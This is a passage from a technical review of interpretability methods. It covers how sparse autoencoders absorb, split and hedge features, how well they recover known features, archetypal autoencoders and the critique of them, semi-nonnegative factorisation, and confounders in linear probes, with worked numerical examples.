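Some errors come from the training objective and would remain even with perfect codes. An example is the earlier hierarchy of "dog" (feature 1) and "labrador" (feature 2), with w1 = (1, 0), w2 = (0, 1) and a value of 1 for each active feature. The only nonzero activations are (1, 1) for labradors and (1, 0) for other dogs. Both dictionaries in the table reconstruct these activations perfectly.

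| | Atoms w1 and w2 | Atoms w1 and (w1 + w2)/√2 |
|---|---|---|
| Other dogs: active latents | 1 | 1 |
| Other dogs: sum of the code | 1 | 1 |
| Labradors: active latents | 2 | 1 |
| Labradors: sum of the code | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average sum if 20% of dogs are labradors | 1.20 | 1.08 |

The second dictionary is sparser by either measure because it uses one latent instead of two on labradors. This error is called *absorption* because the labrador latent has absorbed the dog direction. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) cites a proof by Levine that, with ideal codes, the best dictionary for two such features contains exactly these two atoms.

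The first latent in this dictionary has a single-source direction, w1, but it does not activate on labradors, so it is an unreliable detector of dogs. The labrador latent activates on exactly the right texts, but its direction is 45 degrees away from w2. Someone who knew how the two latents were related could recover w2 by subtraction.

Absorption is less complete if the values of "dog" and "labrador" vary independently. When "dog" has the value 2 and "labrador" 1, the mixed dictionary uses both latents, though the sum of its code is still lower (2.41 instead of 3). When "dog" has the value 1 and "labrador" 2, the mixed dictionary can't reconstruct the activation without a negative coefficient.

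*Splitting* means that several latents share one feature. Suppose every dog text also contains either "indoors" or "outdoors" at 0.3 times the strength of "dog", and all three directions are perpendicular. An SAE with spare latents can use one for indoor dogs and another for outdoor dogs. Each has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with "dog", so both are nearly single-source, but neither is active on all dog texts. If the second feature is as strong as "dog", the similarity drops to 0.71 and the latents are mixtures. Two latents with identical directions would both be single-source, though each might still respond to only some of the texts.

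In *hedging*, a latent mixes correlated features because the dictionary has too few latents or the sparsity setting is wrong. Suppose "dog" is active on 10% of inputs, "park" on 5%, and both together on 4%, again with perpendicular directions and values of 1. If only one latent represents both features, the direction with the smallest squared error is 29 degrees away from "dog", towards "park". The tilt would be 6 degrees if the features were independent and zero if they never occurred together. The tilted latent is not single-source, and its activations don't show how much of "park" it contains.

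A second latent doesn't prevent hedging if the SAE can use only one latent per input (k = 1). Suppose two features each occur alone on 6% of inputs and together on 4%. The best dictionary then has one latent that matches the first feature's direction exactly and another that is tilted 27 degrees from the second feature's direction towards the first.

*Matryoshka* SAEs try to reduce absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. A first latent for "dogs other than labradors" would reconstruct poorly because it would miss every labrador. But the same requirement also encourages hedging. In the dog and labrador example, a single latent that has to reconstruct everything does best when its direction is tilted 13 degrees from "dog" towards "labrador".

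### Theory for trained autoencoders

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study when an SAE with a one-pass encoder recovers the features exactly, whereas earlier uniqueness theorems concern ideal dictionaries and codes. They use the same weights for the encoder and decoder, and omit the biases and the sparsity penalty. They conclude that recovery generally fails unless the features are so sparse that almost every nonzero input has a single active feature. They also assume that no two feature directions have a positive inner product, so the ReLU removes all interference when only one feature is active.

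That condition is very restrictive because at most 2d directions in d dimensions can have pairwise inner products that are all zero or negative. The theorem therefore can't cover a layer with 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions.

Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique when there are as many latents as features, but this is false for a ReLU autoencoder without a sparsity penalty. For example, suppose four features in the plane lie along (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Four latents in the same directions reconstruct every point exactly, and so do four latents rotated by 45 degrees. Excluding the rotated solution requires some pressure towards sparse codes.

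When several features are active, the SAE in their analysis outputs values that are too small or zero. In one example, with three directions at 120 degrees and feature values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. No decoder could distinguish the original values from 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which produce the same activation, but a sparse decoder would at least identify the two stronger features.

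One proposed change to sparse autoencoder training gives less weight in the reconstruction loss to the activation coordinates that appear to mix more features. On Pythia-160M, this raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points when a language model predicted each latent's activity from a description. However, a latent can be easier to describe without having a single-source direction.

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, prove that a different training algorithm, *bias adaptation*, recovers every feature in their model of activations under stated conditions on the data and the SAE. The model treats activations as sparse, nonnegative combinations of features and allows more features than dimensions. Instead of using a sparsity penalty, the algorithm directly controls how often each latent is active. It adjusts the latent's bias during training to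 keep its activations sparse without letting it die. The proof uses a wide SAE to ensure a good starting point.

Chen and colleagues also developed a practical variant, *group bias adaptation*, and tested it on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They report that it matched the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction and learned more consistent latents than TopK. The guarantee applies only to the simpler algorithm on data from the statistical model, so it doesn't show that either algorithm recovers the true features of a language model.

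Training can also get stuck. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study *partial optima*, where changing the encoder or decoder alone can't reduce the loss as long as each latent keeps responding to the same features. Their smallest example has two latents and two perpendicular features, w1 = (1, 0) and w2 = (0, 1), which occur one at a time. One latent responds to both features and the other is dead. The active latent reconstructs both features as (1/2, 1/2), with a total squared error of 1. Rotating it all the way to w1 leaves the total error at 1, because feature 2's reconstruction worsens as fast as feature 1's improves. Only reviving the dead latent would reduce the error, which is a reason to resample dead latents.

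Tang and colleagues prove that such partial optima exist for many ways of dividing the features among the latents, including divisions with absorption, but they don't show how often training ends in one. They also note that when there are more latents than features, an SAE can reach zero loss without recovering any feature. Their analysis approximates the loss by its value on single-source inputs. The error bound requires at most one active feature per input on average, but the average in their benchmark is about ten.

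### Recovery of known features

Plascencia ran an experiment that Levine had proposed as an open problem. The data had 256 random feature directions in 64 dimensions, and active features had values between 1 and 2. Some features could be active only when a parent feature was active, and the share of features in such pairs ranged from none to all. On average, about four to eight features were active, depending on this share. The SAEs had 128, 256 or 512 latents, a ReLU, and an L1 penalty with one of five strengths from 0.0001 to 0.01.

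None of the 200 runs that followed the proposed protocol recovered all the features, and neither did any of 3,300 other runs with a faster, more common training method. Plascencia counted a feature as matched if it had a latent of its own with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. The share of matched features, averaged over the 20 runs at each setting, never exceeded 4.6%. The best settings had 512 latents, and only those settings produced any splitting.

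The autoencoders reconstructed the activations almost perfectly, but in the 200 runs a typical feature's closest latent had a similarity of only about 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.35 for random directions. The codes were also 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones, counting even tiny activations. Plascencia calls this outcome a *diffuse phase*. Training for twice as long at the most promising setting with 256 latents made almost no difference.

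Interference probably accounts for part of the failure. With eight active features, a readout along the true direction of an inactive feature has a typical error of about 0.54. On an average input, around eight inactive features would have readouts above 1, the lowest value an active feature can take, so a one-pass encoder would have trouble finding the sparse code even if it had the true directions.

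No latent merged two features in the way the theory of absorption predicts, but this was a weak test. Each dependent feature was active on only one input in 1,024, so merging it with its parent would barely have reduced the loss. The two features' values also varied independently, which makes a merged direction a poorer fit.

Other types of SAE can do much better. Tang and colleagues tested several on 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, with 16,000 latents. TopK recovered 84.9% of the features at a similarity above 0.95, and BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs did about as well. The ReLU and JumpReLU versions recovered none. The average best similarity for the ReLU version was 0.205, not far above the roughly 0.15 that 16,000 random directions would reach. The test was easy in some respects, with only 1.3 features per dimension and 16 latents per feature. Tang and colleagues also scored the encoder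 directions instead of the decoder directions. Fixing some latents to known feature directions, which they call *feature anchoring*, raised TopK's recovery of the remaining features to 87.6%.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on more crowded data, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and 20 active on average. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and sparsity. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in one of the two data settings. Relative to the feature values, interference was at least as large as in Plascencia's data, so interference alone doesn't determine whether training succeeds.

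| Study | Features | Dimensions | Active on average | Latents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 4–8 | 128–512 | at most 4.6% recovered |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 | 768 | about 10 | 16,000 | none with ReLU, 85% with TopK |
| *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 3,200 | almost none for most types, nearly all with TopK in one setting |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | 34 | 4,096 | best average F1 of 0.88 |

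The last row is the most realistic test. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made artificial features that differ in frequency, are correlated, and form hierarchies in which sibling features are never active together. They used fewer latents than features because SAEs for language models probably have too few as well. They matched each latent to the feature with the most similar direction, then used the F1 score to measure how well the latent's activity predicted that feature. F1 penalizes both false alarms and misses, and a perfect detector scores 1.

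Matryoshka SAEs had the best average F1, about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. This average covers only the features that latents matched, and at least three quarters of the 16,384 features had no latent of their own. Allowing more active latents reduced misses but increased false alarms. Classifiers trained with the true labels reached an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so a linear readout could recover most of the information.

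A latent's activity and its direction need separate scores. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses both kinds of score on the same artificial data to check whether the scores commonly used for language models reflect real recovery. In the absorption example, the labrador latent would have a perfect F1 but a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its feature. The dog latent would have a cosine similarity of 1 but an F1 of 0.89, because it doesn't fire on labradors.

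Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the weakness lies in the SAEs and their training, since the additive model holds exactly in their data. Their results show that an SAE's failure on a language model doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks linear features. The results don't rule out that real activations also depart from the additive model, which would cause further error.

### Discovering unknown concepts

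One defence of SAEs is that they can help researchers discover unknown concepts even if the directions they learn are inexact. Training a probe requires examples labelled for a known property, whereas training an SAE requires no labels. If a latent suggests an unexpected concept, researchers can collect examples of it and test the idea by other means.

This is a good argument for some errors. Someone reading the texts that activate the absorbed labrador latent would identify the concept immediately, even though the latent's direction is 45 degrees off. Shi and colleagues also find that features recovered by imperfect methods have been useful for detection and intervention in particular settings.

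The argument is weaker for hedging, where a latent's most active examples may combine two concepts that the network represents separately. It fails in the diffuse phase, where dozens of latents or more are active on every input and few correspond to a single feature. Good reconstruction doesn't rule out this phase, and interpretable latents are only limited evidence against it. Shi and colleagues note that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points have scored well on several common evaluations.

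A latent can suggest that a layer represents a concept, but the lack of one doesn't show that the concept is missing. The dictionary may have been too narrow to include the concept, or more specific latents may have absorbed its direction.

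## Dictionaries restricted to the data: archetypal autoencoders and semi-nonnegative factorisation

Two SAEs trained on the same activations learn partly different dictionaries if their weights start from different random values, which are set by a number called the *seed*. The seed has nothing to do with the network under study, so the direction of a latent that appears in only one run may be due to chance. Archetypal SAEs are meant to make dictionaries more consistent by building every atom from observed activations.

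### Comparing two dictionaries

The standard *matching score* pairs each atom of one dictionary with a different atom of the other, using the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. For atoms a_1, ..., a_n and a′_1, ..., a′_n of length 1,

score = max over pairings π of (1/n) Σ a_i · a′_π(i).

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing. For example, the dictionaries {(1, 0), (0, 1)} and {(0, 1), (0.8, 0.6)} score 0.9, the average of the best pairing's similarities, 0.8 and 1.

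*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of about 0.5 for TopK SAEs on the vision network DINOv2. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the concepts survive a change of seed and the other half are new, which the paper suggests as a first approximation, or that every atom has moved by 60 degrees.

Scores for individual latents can distinguish these cases. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. Many reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between. This method allowed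 several latents to match the same one in another run, but one-to-one matching gave nearly the same set of matches.

Later work uses the same threshold with fewer runs. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls a latent stable if it has a match in both of two other runs, and unstable if it has a match in neither. A latent that reappears in half of all runs would be called stable a quarter of the time and unstable a quarter of the time. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) is stricter in requiring both the encoder and decoder directions to match, but it ignores the sign of the similarity, so opposite directions also count as a match.

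The unstable latents in GPT-2 were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Automatic descriptions of the unstable latents more often mentioned word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing a set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that unstable latents are often different choices of axes for the same subspace. For example, one run might have latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees in a plane, and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Both sets span the plane, but no latent in one matches a latent in the other, because the closest pairs are 60 degrees apart. Supporting this argument, a classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run worked about equally well on other runs. In their artificial data, SAEs also recovered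 the subspace of a group of features without recovering the individual features. In GPT-2, however, the unstable directions had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768. A subspace that large contains about 60% of the squared length of a random direction, so some overlap between runs is inevitable.

Agreement between runs doesn't show that a direction has a single source. Absorption lowers the training loss whatever the seed, so several runs can learn the same mixture of "dog" and "labrador". The usual cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 also allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees, so that mixture would count as a match for the true "labrador" direction. If a layer has more features than the SAE has latents, two runs can each recover a different set of true features, so disagreement doesn't prove that a latent is wrong.

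### Building atoms from activations

An ordinary SAE can put its decoder directions anywhere in activation space. Fel and colleagues worry that some of these directions have nothing to do with the activations that the network produces. They therefore borrow a constraint from classical archetypal analysis, in which every archetype is a weighted average of data points. If the columns of C are candidate points, the decoder of an *archetypal SAE* is

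W_dec = CB,

where the entries of B are nonnegative and each of its columns sums to one. The encoder and the sparsity rule stay the same as in an ordinary SAE.

Using every activation as a candidate would require too many weights, so Fel and colleagues replaced the activations with 32,000 cluster centres found by k-means, which groups nearby points and averages each group. Training changes B but not C. Because averages lie inside the cloud, the cluster centres can't reach its outer parts. The *relaxed* version therefore adds a correction,

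W_dec = CB + Λ,

and limits the length of each column of Λ to a bound δ.

The table gives their results for dictionaries of 2,000 atoms on DINOv2. Semi-NMF and convex NMF are older factorisation methods with nonnegative coefficients, and the atoms of convex NMF are also combinations of data points.

| Method | Matching score | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with ReLU and L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9% |
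| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |

The relaxed archetypal SAE seemed to combine the consistency of the older methods with the accuracy of an SAE. It also did well on two tests of whether its latents corresponded to known concepts.

In one test, Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects and gave each method as many atoms as there were kinds of object. For each kind, they found the latent and threshold that best predicted whether that kind was present. Archetypal SAEs were right about 95% of the time and TopK SAEs about 82%. But with 20 kinds of object, always answering "absent" is right 80% of the time. The test also measures only how well a latent's activation predicts whether an object is present, so it doesn't show whether the latent's direction is correct.

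The other test compared atoms with the weights that a trained image classifier uses to recognise each class. With 32,000 atoms, the average best alignment on the ConvNeXt network was 0.56 for a relaxed archetypal SAE and 0.17 for a TopK SAE. However, classifier weights are readout directions, not the directions that features add to the activations.

### A shared starting point

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue that the high matching scores come from how the archetypal SAEs are initialised. The public implementation initialises B as an identity matrix, so each atom begins as one cluster centre. Runs with the same C therefore begin with identical decoders and a perfect matching score before any training, even though their encoders start with different random weights. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison began with unrelated decoders.

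Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement between runs at the end of training, from *stabilisation*, in which runs that start far apart move towards the same solution. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the dictionary, because two runs will also agree if they start from the same values and cannot move very far.

To test for stabilisation, they trained pairs of SAEs with 4,096 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M and tracked the average cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) from each atom to its nearest counterpart in the other run. For archetypal SAEs with the usual initialisation, the distance stayed close to zero throughout. When the two runs began with different random values of B and Λ, it fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs with random decoders also started far apart but ended at about 0.17, so the archetypal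 constraint slowed convergence.

They also tested the effects of the constraint and the initialisation separately. In one experiment, they started an archetypal SAE from the cluster centres but removed the constraint on its atoms. In another, they started an ordinary TopK SAE from the same centres. The distance in the table is one minus the matching score, so a lower distance means more agreement.

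| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: R² | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal, constraint removed | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| Ordinary, started from cluster centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The last two rows are identical because removing the constraint turns the archetypal SAE into the ordinary one, so they count as one result. In both networks, the shared starting point produced more agreement without the constraint than with it, and the constraint also worsened reconstruction.

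Their second criticism is that cosine similarity is misleadingly high when activations lie far from the origin, because the activations and their cluster centres then all point in roughly the same direction. The perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0, but adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a similarity of 0.96. Subtracting the mean activation reduced the average similarity between cluster centres from 0.36 to 0.002 in Pythia-160M, and from 0.30 to about zero in DINOv2. Fel and colleagues' paper describes standardising the data, which would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library.

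One of Fel and colleagues' measurements fits this criticism. The *stable rank* of a dictionary is the total squared length of its atoms divided by the largest amount that lies along any one direction. It was 5.9 for their relaxed archetypal dictionary and 142 for the TopK SAE, so a single direction held about 17% of the squared length of the archetypal atoms but only 0.7% for TopK. Fel and colleagues regard the low rank as a sign of useful structure, but a common offset could also produce it.

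The rebuttal shows that the original comparison can't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the initialisation. The rebuttal is weaker evidence about how archetypal SAEs behave in general, because the DINOv2 experiment used only images of rabbits, the language experiments used one layer of one small model, and Brzozowski and Chung did not vary the settings. They also did not repeat the tests with collages and classifier weights, and they leave open whether the constraint has benefits other than stability.

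### What the hull allows

An atom that is a weighted average of real activations can still combine several features, because the activations are themselves mixtures. If a feature never occurs alone, weighted averages may be unable to recover its direction. In the earlier example of two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), no offset and values always between 1 and 2, the activations fill a square with corners (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2). Every point in this square is at least about 27 degrees away from both feature directions. A relaxed archetypal SAE could recover either direction only with a correction of length 1 or more, which is at least as large as the features' smallest value.

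Subtracting the mean activation, (1.5, 1.5), centres the square on the origin, so it now contains a short vector in every direction, including (0.5, 0), which is parallel to the first feature. The same is true of any centred cloud, because the mean lies in the interior of the hull, and of k-means centres if they span the space. After centring, the constraint therefore limits the atoms' length but not their direction. An SAE can make up for short atoms with larger activations, which TopK does not penalise. The poor reconstruction in Brzozowski and Chung's experiments, which used centred data, therefore probably reflects difficulties in training rather than missing directions.

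Despite the shared vocabulary, archetypal SAEs are very different from corner-finding because their atoms can lie anywhere in the hull, not only at its vertices. The k-means centres are averages of typical activations, so they usually lie away from the corners. Classical archetypal analysis pushes archetypes outwards because each data point's coefficients must sum to one, so points outside the archetypes' hull incur an error. An SAE's coefficients need not sum to one, so an atom halfway to a corner is as useful as one at the corner.

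Wedenborg, Dorszewski and colleagues (2026) keep the classical constraint in *Explaining Latent Representations of Neural Networks with Archetypal Analysis*. They apply archetypal analysis directly to the layers of convolutional networks and vision transformers trained to classify images, and explain individual decisions as weighted averages of archetypes. They report that the archetypes are robust and don't depend on the dataset. Classification may suit the method because an image usually belongs to only one class. In a layer where many features can be active together, a robust archetype could still be a combination of features that recurs at the edge of the cloud, like the pairs at the corners of the hexagon.

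### Other routes to consistency

Changing the training objective can also make dictionaries more consistent. Wang and colleagues' *ordered SAE* gives its latents a fixed order. Training chooses a cut-off ℓ at random and reconstructs each activation using only those active latents that are among the first ℓ. In symbols, it minimises the average over ℓ of

‖h − b − (z_1 a_1 + ... + z_ℓ a_ℓ)‖²,

where z_i is the activation of latent i and a_i is its decoder direction. This extends the Matryoshka SAE, which uses only a few cut-offs and leaves the order within each group undetermined. Early latents contribute to more of the reconstructions, so they should learn the most frequent features.

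The matching score ignores the order of the latents, so a fixed order can raise the score only if it leads training to more similar directions. Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 artificial features in 80 dimensions, with five active at once and some active much more often than others. They also froze the latents one by one during training, starting with the first.

| SAE | Matching score between runs | Matching score with true features |
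|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 0.572 | 0.479 |
| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.538 | 0.502 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.531 | 0.480 |
| Ordered | 0.664 | 0.814 |

The ordinary SAEs resembled one another more than they resembled the true features, so runs can share errors. The ordered SAEs resembled the true features more than they resembled one another. But their advantage depended on the data. When 32 features in 16 dimensions were about equally frequent, ordered, TopK and Matryoshka SAEs all scored about 0.9 against the true features.

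On Gemma-2-2B, the ordered SAE's early latents were more consistent than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but its later latents were less consistent, and its average consistency over all 4,096 latents was lower. In Pythia-70M, two ordered SAEs trained on different datasets had a matching score of about 0.8 if they started from the same seed. Wang and colleagues suspect that they matched partly because later latents barely move during training. If so, this agreement shares a cause with the agreement described in Brzozowski and Chung's criticism of archetypal SAEs.

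*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) proposes requiring each latent's encoder and decoder directions to have an inner product of 1. If an activation contains only one latent's direction, the encoder then computes that latent's value correctly, apart from the bias. On Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents, the aligned SAEs agreed more closely with each other than ordinary TopK SAEs did throughout training.

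Gerasimov and colleagues instead collected latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialised a new SAE with those that reappeared most often. After brief training, the new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had more latents that other runs reproduce. Because this procedure selects latents for agreement between runs, it would keep an error that the runs share and could drop a real but rare feature.

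### Semi-nonnegative factorisation

*Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation*, or semi-NMF, fits X ≈ WF as NMF does, but requires only the coefficients F to be nonnegative, so it also works on activations with negative entries.

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) applied semi-NMF to the neuron activations in the MLP layers of language models, so each column of W describes a group of neurons that tend to be active together. An MLP computes these activations from the residual stream, multiplies them by an output matrix and adds the result back to the stream. Multiplying a column of W by the output matrix therefore gives the direction that the group adds to the residual stream.

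The algorithm starts from random matrices and repeats these steps.

1. Hold F fixed and update the directions by regularised least squares: W ← XFᵀ(FFᵀ + λI)⁻¹, where λ is a small positive number.
2. Hold W fixed and multiply each entry of F by the square root of the matching entry of ([WᵀX]₊ + [WᵀW]₋F) / ([WᵀX]₋ + [WᵀW]₊F). The division is entry by entry, [ ]₊ keeps the positive entries, and [ ]₋ keeps the sizes of the negative ones.
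3. Keep only the largest entries of each column of W, by absolute value, and set the rest to zero.
4. Rescale each feature's coefficients to length 1 and its direction to compensate.

Step 2 never produces a negative coefficient. For example, if there is one neuron, the direction is 1 and the activation is 4, then a coefficient that starts at 1 is multiplied by √(4/1) and becomes 2. Repeating the step gives 2.83, then 3.36, and the values approach 4. If the activation is −4, the numerator is zero, so the coefficient becomes zero and stays there.

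Step 3 limits the number of neurons in each direction, whereas an SAE's sparsity limits the number of features active on each input. In GPT-2 Small, Shafran and colleagues kept 5% of the entries, or about 150 neurons. This helps to identify a feature only if the network uses few neurons for it. If two features lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, as in the earlier example of polysemanticity, keeping one neuron per direction would return the axes instead of the features. Without step 3, semi-NMF has even more solutions than ordinary NMF, because its directions can have negative entries.

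Shafran and colleagues fitted 100 to 400 features to activations from 200 sentences about 20 chosen concepts. That is far fewer features than there are neurons in each MLP layer, since GPT-2 Small has 3,072 per layer and the other models have more. The method doesn't have to separate all the overlapping features in a superposed layer, but it can find only features that matter in the chosen sentences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls semi-NMF competitive with SAEs in small evaluations but notes that large systematic comparisons are still limited.

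In the concept-detection test, a language model described each feature from the inputs that activated it most, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five that didn't. The score is the log ratio of the feature's average similarity to the fitting sentences over its average similarity to the others. More than 75% of the semi-NMF features scored above zero in the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The semi-NMF features did about as well as or better than those from large public SAEs, and better than those from SAEs with 100 latents trained on the same sentences. A positive score requires only that the feature respond more to the fitting sentences than to the others, so a direction that mixes related features can pass.

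They also added each direction to the model's activations while it continued the words "I think that". A language model then rated how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. They tried seven strengths with both signs and kept each feature's best result. Semi-NMF directions steered better than SAE directions in every layer tested. They often matched or beat *difference-in-means* directions, which are supervised and computed by subtracting the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences that express a known concept. But for later layers, the descriptions came from the words that each direction promotes or suppresses most, so the test favours directions with a clear effect on the output, whether they carry one feature or several.

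The weekday features show that a useful direction can have more than one source. In a factorisation of sentences about time, the features for the seven days shared a core group of neurons, and each also had its own neurons. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the core raised the logits (the scores from which the model computes next-token probabilities) of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. The direction for "Monday" therefore contains a general weekday component and one specific to Monday, much as an absorbed "labrador" latent contains the direction for "dog".

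## Probes: directions found from labelled examples

To build a *probe*, researchers choose a property, such as "mentions a dog", collect inputs with and without it, and look for a direction in activation space that separates the two classes. Dictionary methods instead produce directions first, and people then have to work out what they mean. Probing requires neither sparsity nor pure observations, and a few hundred examples may be enough. But the direction can reflect any difference between the two classes, including unintended ones.

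### Two ways to use the labels

The simplest method averages the activations of each class and subtracts. If μ⁺ is the average activation with the property and μ⁻ the average without it, the *mean difference* is

δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

The other method fits a linear classifier. *Logistic regression* chooses a vector a and a bias c so that a · h + c, once mapped to the range from 0 to 1, is close to 1 for one class and 0 for the other, and a is then the direction. The *Fisher discriminant* is a related direction with an explicit formula, Σ_W⁻¹δ, where Σ_W is the covariance of the activations around their own class means. It maximises the ratio of the scores' variance between classes to their variance within each class.

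The mean difference depends only on the class centres, while logistic regression uses every example to improve the classification, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out. How much the two directions differ varies by concept and model. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), their average cosine similarity for compassion was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but 0.80 (an angle of 37 degrees) in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more. A strong penalty on large weights can also make the two directions agree closely, because it pulls logistic regression towards the mean difference.

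### What the mean difference contains

In the additive model, the average activation of a class is b plus the sum of each feature's average value times its direction. Subtracting one class from the other removes b, and it removes the noise if the noise is unrelated to the label. What remains is

δ = Σ (m_j⁺ − m_j⁻) w_j, summed over all features j,

where m_j⁺ is the mean of f_j on inputs with the label and m_j⁻ is its mean on inputs without it. Apart from lucky cancellations, δ is parallel to w_i only if every other feature has the same mean in both classes.

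The three features with directions in the plane each have value 0 or 1, and the inputs are labelled by feature 1. Feature 2 tends to occur with feature 1, and feature 3 is independent of both.

| Feature | Mean with feature 1 | Mean without feature 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The mean difference is w1 + 0.4 w2 = (0.8, 0.346), about 23 degrees from w1. Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't reduce this angle. Feature 2 is a *confounder*, meaning that it also varies with the label.

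Confounders are common in real data. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained accent probes on a speech model, but the Welsh and New Zealand accents each had only one speaker, so the probes for those accents partly detect the speaker's voice. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that in a dataset of human and AI-written text, the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. When they ran a logistic regression probe for AI authorship on other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, note that mean differences pick up unrelated concepts from the positive examples, especially in early layers, where activations still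 differ greatly from token to token.

Random label errors do less harm than systematic ones. With classes of equal size, flipping a quarter of the labels at random halves the length of δ but leaves its direction unchanged. Systematic errors change the direction. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels in a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and that many of the disputed sentences looked ungrammatical but were labelled grammatical.

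Small samples also create chance imbalances in the other features. Suppose a layer has 100,000 features, each independently active with value 1 on one input in 5,000. With 100 examples per class, these imbalances add a random vector about 0.63 long to w_i, which turns the mean difference about 32 degrees away from w_i. With 1,000 examples per class, the angle falls to about 11 degrees.

Computing the direction twice, from separate halves of the data, can reveal this kind of error. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) did this for two models. At the last token of English text, the mean differences from the two halves had cosine similarities of 0.86 and 0.88, while the logistic regression weights had similarities of 0.52 and 0.68. In Yoruba, the two halves barely agreed in one of the models by either method (0.11 and −0.02). The paper used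 fixed settings for logistic regression and did not choose the layer to suit it, so better tuning might narrow the gap between the methods. High agreement also doesn't rule out systematic confounders, since both halves contain them.

### Matched pairs

The formula suggests a remedy: choose inputs that differ in only one property. Take two sentences that are identical except that feature i is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Subtracting their activations gives

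h⁺ − h⁻ = w_i + noise,

even if 20 other features are active in both. A perfect pair is therefore as useful as a single-source input with a known offset, and it doesn't require the feature to occur alone. The average over many pairs is still the difference of the class means. Pairing only makes the other terms in the formula zero, because, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) puts it, the subtraction cancels whatever the pair shares. It also removes chance imbalances in the shared features.

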